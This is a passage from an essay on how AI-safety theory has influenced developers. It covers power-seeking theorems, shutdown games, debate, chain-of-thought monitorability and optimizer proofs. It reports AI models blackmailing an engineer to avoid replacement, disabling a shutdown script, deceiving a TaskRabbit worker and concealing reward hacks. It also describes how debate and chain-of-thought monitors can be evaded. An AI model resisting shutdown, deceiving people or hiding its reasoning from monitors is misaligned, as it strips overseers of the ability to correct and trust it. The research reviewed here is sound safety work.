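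The most careful defense is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney describes a position by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it makes available. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, practically every agent that cares about anything will choose the first position and accept some risk to reach it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent could do nothing and get roughly the same lottery as a dead one.

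Tarsney admits that real options are rarely so easy to compare, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. He proves that no definition of power that works for all goals can rank every pair of options. The prediction is more useful for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome would have little reason to prefer another position. The theorems are therefore most informative about systems far more powerful than any a developer can test, and least informative about ordinary choices.

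### Evaluations of power-seeking

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 contains the clearest documented link between the theorems and practice. OpenAI explained its interest in testing for power-seeking by writing that such behavior is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents, citing Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, and Krakovna and Kramar. It also cited Carlsmith's report and a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell as sources on the size of the risk. OpenAI's claim about optimality left out the theorems' conditions and their special sense of "most."

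The tests drew little on this mathematics. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, checked whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources, and found them ineffective at both. In one exercise, the model persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to have a vision impairment. These tests measured what the model could do, whereas the theorems concern which options an agent tends to choose.

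Other evaluations measure something closer to inclination:

- In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used language models to write large sets of test questions, including some about power, resources and shutdown. Larger models expressed more desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals, and RLHF increased the stated desire to avoid shutdown.
- MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Alexander Pan and colleagues, uses 134 text adventure games with labels for harmful acts and for gains in economic, physical and social power. Agents that had trained to maximize their score tended to seek power and cause harm.
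- Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a fictional office in which the model learns that a new system will replace it and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 84% of trials even when the replacement supposedly shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it almost no choice except blackmail or acceptance.

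None of these evaluations calculates power as Turner and colleagues define it, which requires averaging over reward functions. The evaluations' categories, such as survival, resources and keeping one's goals, match the lists that Omohundro and Bostrom drew up years before the theorem. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) also traces the tradition from Omohundro through Bostrom to Carlsmith, with the theorems as later support.

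The power-seeking theorems therefore pass the first test of influence, but only because one system card cites them as a reason for testing. They probably fail the second, because Carlsmith's report and the older arguments had already given evaluators a reason to look for power-seeking, and evaluators could have written the tasks without a theorem. Nobody has measured an effect of the theorems on the quality of any test, and no developer is known to have changed a training method because of them.

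### The off-switch game

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell studied when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch enabled. In their off-switch game, the robot's goal is to satisfy a person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

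Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows whether the action is good, they will allow it when it is and stop it when it isn't, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gains 4 by letting the person decide instead of acting at once. More generally, a robot that expects the person to choose correctly never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

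Human error weakens this result. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 20%, this is 4, and waiting is still better than acting. At 40% the two are equal, and above that the robot does better by ignoring the person. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot should defer only if the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good would therefore override anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. If its confidence is misplaced, the override is the mistake the switch was meant to prevent.

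Later work found further gaps. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot may disregard shutdown commands if its designers gave it a mistaken model of the possible rewards. In 2024 Andrew Garber and colleagues proved that even when the person is perfectly rational, an optimal robot may avoid shutdown if it has seen things the person hasn't. Clark describes the opposite extreme, an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in human correction, so people's power to override it can only reduce its expected success.

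### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant learns about the reward by watching the person act.

In ordinary RLHF, developers train the policy as if the reward model were correct. An assistant in an assistance game stays uncertain about the person's goals while it works, so it has a reason to ask questions, hold off on irreversible steps, and accept correction. This approach takes more computation because the assistant has to track every goal the person might have and predict how the person will respond to its actions. For years, that limited researchers to very small problems.

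*AssistanceZero*, a 2025 paper by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, made the approach work on a much larger problem. The assistant helps a person build a house in the game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible plans the person has in mind. The method extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network also predicts the person's next actions and the hidden reward, and the search uses both predictions to plan under uncertainty. The assistant outperformed assistants trained by standard reinforcement learning or by imitation, and in a study with human players, its help meant they needed fewer actions to finish a building.

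The method comes directly from the theory and its effect was measured, but the setting is a game. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest ways to apply assistance games to language models, where the model of the user would have to cover anything a user might want. As of December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have trained a production chatbot this way.

### Thornley's theorems

Assistance games aim to make an agent want correction. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has asked instead whether an agent could be useful and not care when people shut it down. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proved three theorems showing that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

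An agent has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button if it values being shut down and staying on differently. Suppose it assigns a value of 10 to a future in which nobody presses the button and 4 to one in which somebody does, and each is equally likely. Its expected value is 7, so it would give up as much as 3 in value to block the button. If the values were reversed, it would give up as much as 3 to get someone to press it. A more patient agent will give up far more to stay on. An agent that receives a reward of 1 per day values its future at about 10 if its daily discount factor is 0.9, and at about 100 if the factor is 0.99.

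Making the two futures exactly equal in value is unreliable if the agent can rank every pair of options, because the smallest improvement to either future makes the agent prefer it. Thornley therefore proposes agents that can't rank every pair. Someone choosing between two careers may have no preference, and still have none after one of them offers an extra $100 a year. Similarly, Thornley wants agents to have preferences between futures with the same shutdown time, but not between futures with different shutdown times. He argues that such an agent won't give up anything to change when it is shut down.

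Clark, whose own argument assumes an agent that can rank everything, acknowledges that an agent of Thornley's kind falls outside it.

Thornley and four colleagues tested a training method based on this idea in 2024. Their agents moved around small grids, collecting coins and sometimes pressing a button that delayed shutdown. The reward was based on the value of the coins an agent collected divided by the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so longer runs earned no bonus. The reward also shrank when the agent kept choosing the same length of run. The agents learned to choose between shorter and longer runs more or less at random, and to collect coins effectively in either case. Agents with an ordinary reward learned to pick one length consistently.

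These experiments are unusual because a philosophical theorem led to a reward function that researchers could program and test. They show that training can produce the pattern of choice in a grid, but not that a capable agent would keep it in new situations or leave a real off switch alone. No developer is known to have adopted the method.

### Shutdown in current practice

Most tests of shutdown in language models observe behavior directly. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models a series of math problems and warned them that a script would shut the machine down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the prompt also told it to allow the shutdown. The instruction didn't change the possible actions or their consequences, so the power-seeking theorem can't explain the difference. Palisade suggested that training on math and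 coding problems may have rewarded models for getting around obstacles, an explanation based on a particular kind of training rather than on goals in general.

Developers also try to produce deference directly. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine human oversight, partly because imperfect training might have given it mistaken values without its knowing. This reasoning resembles the off-switch game, but anyone could reach it without the mathematics. A robot in the game stops deferring once it is confident enough, whereas Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude's safety to depend on whether Claude accepts the argument for it.

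## Complexity theory and the supervision of stronger models

People can correct a model only if they can tell when it is wrong, and that gets harder once the model writes proofs or programs that they can't fully check. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, has long studied a similar situation, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. AI researchers have taken two ideas from the field. One is to have models argue against each other in front of a judge. The other is that a model can't do long step-by-step reasoning without writing some of it down.

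### Debate and PSPACE

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI agents to argue over an answer while a human judge decides who wins. They compared ways of supervising a model with classes of problems:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. This corresponds to tasks that people can demonstrate themselves.
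- NP contains the problems where a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. This corresponds to ordinary preference training, where people judge answers they could not have produced.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. With perfect play, a debate in front of a polynomial-time judge can settle any of them.

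The proof uses a textbook result from complexity theory: any PSPACE problem is equivalent to asking whether the first player in a certain game can always win. This means that the first player has an opening move such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is another good move, and so on until the final position, which the judge can easily score.

A small version of an example from the 2018 paper shows how a debate narrows a long argument to one step. Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob challenges the 11, so Alice divides that range too, into 6 from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100. Bob then challenges the 5. After seven divisions, Alice is left claiming that 87 is prime. The judge sees that 87 is 3 × 29, and Bob wins. Because each division halves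 the range, numbers up to a billion billion would take only about 60 rounds, and the judge would still only have to check Alice's addition and test one number.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) extends the theorem by counting how many places in a debate the judge has to look at. For any problem that debate can settle, this number needs to grow only with the logarithm of the question's length.

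These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake on the final step. Irving and colleagues called the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. A proof that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that training will find it, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory.

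In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents took turns choosing the pixels, with one of them arguing for a wrong digit.

### Obfuscated arguments

Bob wins the debate about primes because he can always tell which half is wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and colleagues described debates between people in which the honest debater could not locate the error. A dishonest debater could break a false claim into steps so that both debaters knew one step was false but neither knew which.

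Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he has to pick a range to challenge, he will probably pick a wrong one and lose.

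*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her argument in full. If checking it takes T steps, Bob can repeat them and point to the first mistake. Each debater's work is roughly proportional to T, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments. When people's judgments vary at random, the theorem assumes that small changes in them have a limited effect on the result. If the result can change by up to K times as much as the judgments do, the protocol needs on the order of K² human judgments. The main drawback is the argument's length. For a large software change, Alice would need documentation that answers every plausible criticism in advance.

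Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the short debates but changed Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one of his numbers and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Bob no longer has to find a flaw in Alice's argument, because if Alice can't find it either, she can't reliably show that any of his numbers is wrong.

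In a simplified example, Alice's argument needs all 100 of its steps to be true, but one is false and nobody knows which. Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being true. Treating the steps as independent gives the whole argument only a 37% chance of being right, so Alice hasn't proved her claim. But an honest Alice with 100 true steps could lose in the same way if the judge can't reliably tell 99% from 100%.

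The theorem requires an honest prover to have a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. A program that passes many overlapping tests might have such an argument, but a claim that depends on every step in a long chain might not. If a true claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. An honest Bob can still beat false arguments on average, using computation comparable to Alice's. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

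### Experiments with weaker judges

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on questions about short stories. Strong language models that had read the story debated the answers, and weaker models or people who had not read it acted as judges. The debaters could quote passages, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Model judges answered 76% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48% without help, and human judges answered 88%, compared with 60%.

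It is fairer to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In a 2023 study with human debaters, Julian Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to trust one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

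The judge in the story experiments lacked information, but the supervisor of a stronger model may have all the information and still not understand it. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate in both situations, using nine sets of questions on subjects such as reading, mathematics and science. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but when everyone had the same information, the results of that comparison were mixed. The mixed results are a serious limitation because the theory is mainly meant for judges who are less capable than the debaters.

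Joshua Engels and colleagues measured in 2025 how oversight weakens as the gap in ability between a supervisor and a stronger model grows. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. When the supervisor was rated 400 points below the model, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game but about 10% of the time in a game about finding hidden flaws in code.

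*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that prior knowledge would not count as a benefit of debating. Debate made human judges more accurate, especially those who started out less confident. Its effect on weaker language models acting as judges ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. This complicates the use of debate in training, because developers would need verdicts on far more debates than people could read and would probably use a model to judge most of them.

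In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested a related idea, the prover-verifier game. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to judge them. The team trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions and a "sneaky" one to write wrong solutions, both to convince the verifier. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately. Training only for correct answers made the solutions harder to check, and people made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging them. The more readable solutions were somewhat less accurate, which the team called a "legibility tax."

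### Debate's place in training

Researchers have also trained models to debate. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training a model to win debates against itself made its judge slightly more accurate, while similar training for consultancy did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) use debate to set the reward in training. The paper on RLAIF (reinforcement learning with feedback from a model instead of people) lists larger training runs and "fuzzy" tasks that no program can score as future work. Debate would be most useful on those fuzzy tasks, since developers can use verifiable rewards for the rest.

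The published training recipes for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Olmo 3 and Mellum 2 contain no debate stage. OpenAI came closer in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in ChatGPT's code to human reviewers. The company said it had begun building such critics into its process for collecting human feedback. This method is only one turn of a debate, since nobody answers the critic, and a developer could adopt it without knowing the theorem.

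Debate also appears in a draft safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Their argument rests on four claims: that the agent has become good at debating, that this skill implies it is mostly honest, that it will stay honest after deployment, and that its work can tolerate some errors. The debate theorems support only the second claim, and only under their assumptions. The team presented the sketch as a list of problems to solve, not as a case developers could already use.

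The debate theorems have clearly influenced research, and the experiments measured how much debate helps judges. But there is no documented effect on how developers train or evaluate deployed models, so by the definition used here the theorems are inert. The largest laboratories disclose too little to rule out private use.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The other idea from complexity theory concerns the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. A transformer processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. During a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late result can reach the first layer only if the model writes a token and reads it in the next pass. The text a model writes while working toward an answer is called its chain of thought.

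Suppose someone shuffles five cups many times and asks which one hides the ball. A model can write down the ball's position after each shuffle. If it writes nothing down, it has to combine all the shuffles within its layers. If a standard conjecture is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this for sequences of every length.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a chain of thought adds little to what a transformer can compute if the chain grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but considerably more if it grows in proportion to the input's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also includes tests of the theory on four arithmetic problems. Three of them have to be solved step by step, and transformers succeeded on those only with a chain of thought.

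Extra layers can also help. If a model combines neighboring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, it can handle 1,024 shuffles in 10 rounds and about a million in 20. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve problems of this kind and tell whether two points in a network are connected. A large model can therefore solve some problems at every length that matters in practice, even though they are impossible in theory for a fixed-depth transformer.

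### From depth to readable reasoning

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that if a task requires enough steps in sequence, a model has to put some of its reasoning into text, where a person or another model can look for signs of bad intentions. The paper's many authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) makes this argument quantitative. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out without producing something readable. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a computer can add two pairs at once and then add the results. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the depth between one token and the next is at most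 4,490 for the smallest model analyzed and 11,662 for the largest.

The length of the text has little effect on this limit, but the model's design can change it greatly. Some experimental models feed their internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a token. If the smallest of these Gemma models did so 1,000 times before answering, the limit would rise to about 4.5 million, and the model would produce no readable text during those steps.

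The argument that limited depth forces models to reason in readable text has several weaknesses. A model can perform thousands of operations in sequence, with vast numbers running in parallel, which may be enough for some harmful plans without written reasoning. The theorems also require only that information pass through tokens, not that the tokens mean what they appear to mean, so a model could in principle hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on tasks that models could do only with a chain of thought, and found that the models struggled to evade a monitor.

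Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed a version of the measure that developers can calculate before training. They deliberately count a chain of thought as readable if the model first learned its tokens from human text, even if later training makes it unintelligible. By this measure, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Developers can therefore use the measure as a warning about changes in architecture, but not to judge whether anyone can follow a particular model's reasoning.

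### The dispute over Astra

A public dispute over these ideas began in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that such a model passes its internal results through the same layers several times without writing anything in between. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning readable. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also co-wrote the 2025 paper, in which he and his co-authors asked developers to report how well others could monitor their models' reasoning, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

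Even so, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than earlier models, mostly because it writes shorter and less informative chains of thought. It can also do many more tasks without writing any. In the test from the LessWrong post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, the tasks Astra could complete without written reasoning were about seven times as long as GPT-4's. Even if Astra's depth doubled, depth alone is a poor explanation for a gain that large.

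Better pretraining probably accounts for part of the gain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more without a chain of thought when their base model predicts text better, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence of the link with pretraining. The theorems limit what a model of a given depth can do, but earlier models may have been far below that limit. If so, the falling pretraining loss that Pachocki reported in November will keep reducing what models need to write down, even if their depth stays the same.

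One part of the theory has held up so far. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. It concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't need a chain of thought.

### Whether developers use the depth argument

The usual reasons for not training on a model's reasoning come from experience, not complexity theory. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it said that it could monitor the model's thoughts only if the model was free to express them unaltered. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalizing a model for writing about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it. Google reported a similar result in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small experimental run that trained on the chain of thought, the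 share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A theorem about depth can't rule this out, because even if a model needs to write down its calculations, it may not need to write down its motives.

Developers also measure the readability of the chain of thought directly. OpenAI gives the chain of thought to a second model and checks whether that model can detect misbehavior. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, uses 43 benchmarks to test what models can do without written reasoning. Such tests reflect the distinction between tasks that need a chain of thought and tasks that don't, but evaluators can run them without a theorem.

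The depth argument has had more influence on the choice of architecture. OpenAI's replies are public evidence that it limited looping to keep reasoning readable and that its chief scientist treats depth as a relevant measure. This meets the first test for the argument, though not for any particular theorem. Practice might have been the same without the theorems, because it is obvious that a model which writes less leaves less to read. But the theorems did supply a quantity that a developer can limit before training. The third test has not been met, because nobody has published an experiment that varies only a model's depth and measures how well a monitor can follow its reasoning.

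Sheffield and colleagues want developers to report each model's depth. For secret architectures, they suggest giving it as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is public. Pachocki's statement came close to this, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't convert his factor of two into an actual depth.

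## How results reach laboratories

The argument about model depth reached OpenAI directly, because the company's chief scientist had co-written a paper that makes it. Most theorists work outside AI companies, in universities or small nonprofits, and have to persuade engineers whose methods already work. Researchers have argued for decades about how much engineers lose by ignoring theorists.

### The dispute over theory in machine learning

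Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, accused his fellow statisticians of producing "irrelevant theory." He estimated that 98% of them assumed a simple random process had generated their data, then proved things about that process, which might have little to do with nature. In one project during his 13 years as a consultant, Breiman used a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical compounds with 95% accuracy. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what model Breiman had assumed for the data. Breiman preferred to judge a method by its accuracy on new cases, as AI developers do now.

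Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht made nearly the opposite complaint in 2017, when they accepted a prize at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They said the field had become alchemy. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that by "alchemy" they meant a way of working that gets practical results, and that they were concerned about the growing gap between what works and what anyone understands.

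In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them, and gave the example of the steam engine, which came before thermodynamics. He also said that the field had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, although they worked, because it demanded theoretical guarantees. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a theorist's blog post, takes its title from LeCun's image for researchers who stick to methods they can analyze. The post compares machine learning to cryptography before it had modern foundations. This comparison is less encouraging for theorists than it looks, because a cryptographer can't test a cipher against attacks that nobody has thought of, while a developer can measure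 a model's loss the same day.

Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, answered that the problem was one of teaching and that math for its own sake wouldn't help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. The next year, he and several colleagues proposed ablations of new algorithms and basic sanity tests on their results, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*. Neither practice requires a theorem, and LeCun would have had little reason to object to them.

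In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues defend theory and return to the steam engine, pointing out that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines. They concede that developers still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily practice. They expect a theory that resembles physics, which would predict averages, such as a model's loss, instead of proving worst-case bounds, and would be tested by experiment. Their examples of theory that already helps include scaling laws, the transfer of hyperparameters from small models to large ones, and optimizers such as Muon. None of these has a proof that covers the models developers train, so the theory they defend is closer to the kind Breiman wanted than to the kind he attacked.

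### Adam and AMSGrad

Most developers of language models have used an optimizer whose original convergence proof was wrong. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. At each step it changes the parameter by

−α × m / √v

where α is the learning rate. Two settings between 0 and 1, β₁ for m and β₂ for v, control how slowly the averages forget old gradients. When Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014, they included a proof that, on convex problems, its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice of parameters.

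Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, showed that Adam's convergence proof wrongly assumes that α/√v never increases. In fact, it rises whenever a large gradient fades from the average. Their counterexample has a single parameter x between −1 and 1, and the slope of the loss repeats the pattern 3, −1, −1. These slopes add up to 1, so the best choice is x = −1. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Adam divides the large gradient by 2.86 but the two small ones by only 1.31 and 1.04. The three steps are −1.05α, +0.76α and +0.97α, which add up to +0.68α, so Adam drifts to x = 1, the worst point.

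Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that divides by the largest √v so far. In the example, its steps settle at −1.05α, +0.35α and +0.35α, so it moves in the right direction overall. In their preliminary experiments, AMSGrad did about as well as Adam or better.

Reddi and colleagues proved that whenever β₁ is less than √β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails to converge. This covers more than settings like β₂ = 0.1, which nobody would use to train a language model. Heilman and Mohanty (2026), in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, note that the settings for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 (β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95) meet the condition. They also found such problems for every other setting, and for AdamW and Muon. The harm in these problems can be slight, since the large slope is only just over 2 and the two small slopes nearly cancel it.

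PyTorch, a standard software library for training neural networks, includes AMSGrad as an option in its Adam function, so developers can switch to it by changing one word from False to True. The default is still False, and Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam appears to remain more widely used. AMSGrad's own convergence proof also had a flaw. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) repairs the proof for some settings and modifies the algorithm for the rest.

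*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the best explanation of Adam's success. Reddi and colleagues chose Adam's settings and then designed a problem on which they fail, whereas a developer has a fixed problem and tunes the settings to suit it. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed problem, Adam gets to or near a point where the gradient is zero, provided that β₂ is above some threshold and β₁ is less than √β₂. The threshold is higher for smaller batches, so they advise anyone whose training is going badly to raise β₂, especially with small batches. Other teams' experiments on language models support this advice, but those teams didn't need the theorem to find it.

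The proof that Adam can fail led researchers to invent several new optimizers. It had little visible effect on language model training, probably because developers saw their losses falling and so had no problem to fix.

### MIRI and logical induction

AI alignment researchers have also disagreed about how much to rely on theory. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR AI in 2024, summarizes interviews with 17 safety experts. Nine of them thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments. They mostly meant the long informal arguments of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, which are not theorems, but four extended the criticism to theoretical research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that theory-only projects had not worked that well and that he expected the same of the current ones.

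Much of this criticism concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which studied the mathematics of idealized reasoners. Evan Hubinger defended its approach, saying that researchers at the time had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he said the best work now is all empirical. The interviewer warned that the sample might not be representative, and no one from MIRI was available to answer.

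MIRI gave a different reason for changing course. In December 2020 its director, Nate Soares, wrote that a largely unpublished research effort begun in 2017 had mostly failed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its team working on the mathematical foundations of agents left later that year. MIRI had concluded that theory was too slow, but it may still have thought theory was the right kind of work.

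MIRI's most admired result is probably logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. They describe a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. They wanted prices that would prevent any trader with a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

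Suppose each statement is that a particular, very distant digit of π is 7, and no fast method can predict those digits. If the market kept pricing the shares at 30 cents, a trader could sell one share in each statement. About one in ten would pay out $1, so the trader would gain 20 cents a share on average, and the total profit would grow without limit. To prevent this, the prices must approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard for all such traders at once, and that its probabilities have many other desirable properties.

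The algorithm is far too slow to run on anything but toy problems, and the theorem describes what happens eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. No developer is known to have used either to train or evaluate a model. The result answered a hard question about reasoning under uncertainty, but it is inert by the definition used here.

### The turn to pragmatic research

Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in a 2026 history of the field that its turn away from theory had also gone wrong. Around 2018, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike each proposed a way to supervise models stronger than their supervisors, with Irving proposing debate. In Ngo's account, their engineering work soon became disconnected from these proposals. They and their colleagues applied RLHF to language models as a first step, and the leading laboratories turned the results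 into products, but the next step mostly never followed. Ngo thinks researchers could by then justify almost any improvement in capabilities as alignment work.

The replies were mixed. The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team objected that some of Ngo's recommendations, such as restricting which questions researchers ask, seemed contrary to real scientific progress. Ngo answered that he didn't want such restrictions. An OpenAI researcher who had been studying overoptimization at the time agreed that Ngo had captured many of the dynamics, but didn't recognize their own reasoning in his account.

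Jan Kulveit works on the theory of interacting agents in Prague, outside the AI laboratories. In early 2023 his group thought of several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to pursue them. He wrote that nobody gives credit for steps not taken. The group also had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding improved in 2026.

If Ngo is right, hiring theorists does not reliably bring theory into a laboratory. Christiano and Irving both worked at OpenAI, where they helped build a training method that is now standard, but debate did not move beyond research papers.

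### Staff, code and cost

People who already adjust models after pretraining are best placed to adopt a result. Arb Research, in its third annual review of technical AI safety, estimates that more than 500 people do this work full-time, mostly in the laboratories' post-training teams. They can most easily try a result that comes as code. μP came as code and also had the advantage of several authors at OpenAI.

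Neither a company's involvement in the research nor a method's ease of use is enough by itself to get a result adopted. OpenAI researchers wrote most of the hallucination paper, yet the company's later system card did not use the scoring they recommended. AMSGrad was easy to try, but most developers left it off. Extra computation can rule out a method that works, as it probably did for sharpness-aware minimization, but developers still need a reason to switch to a method that requires little.

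### Two text watermarks

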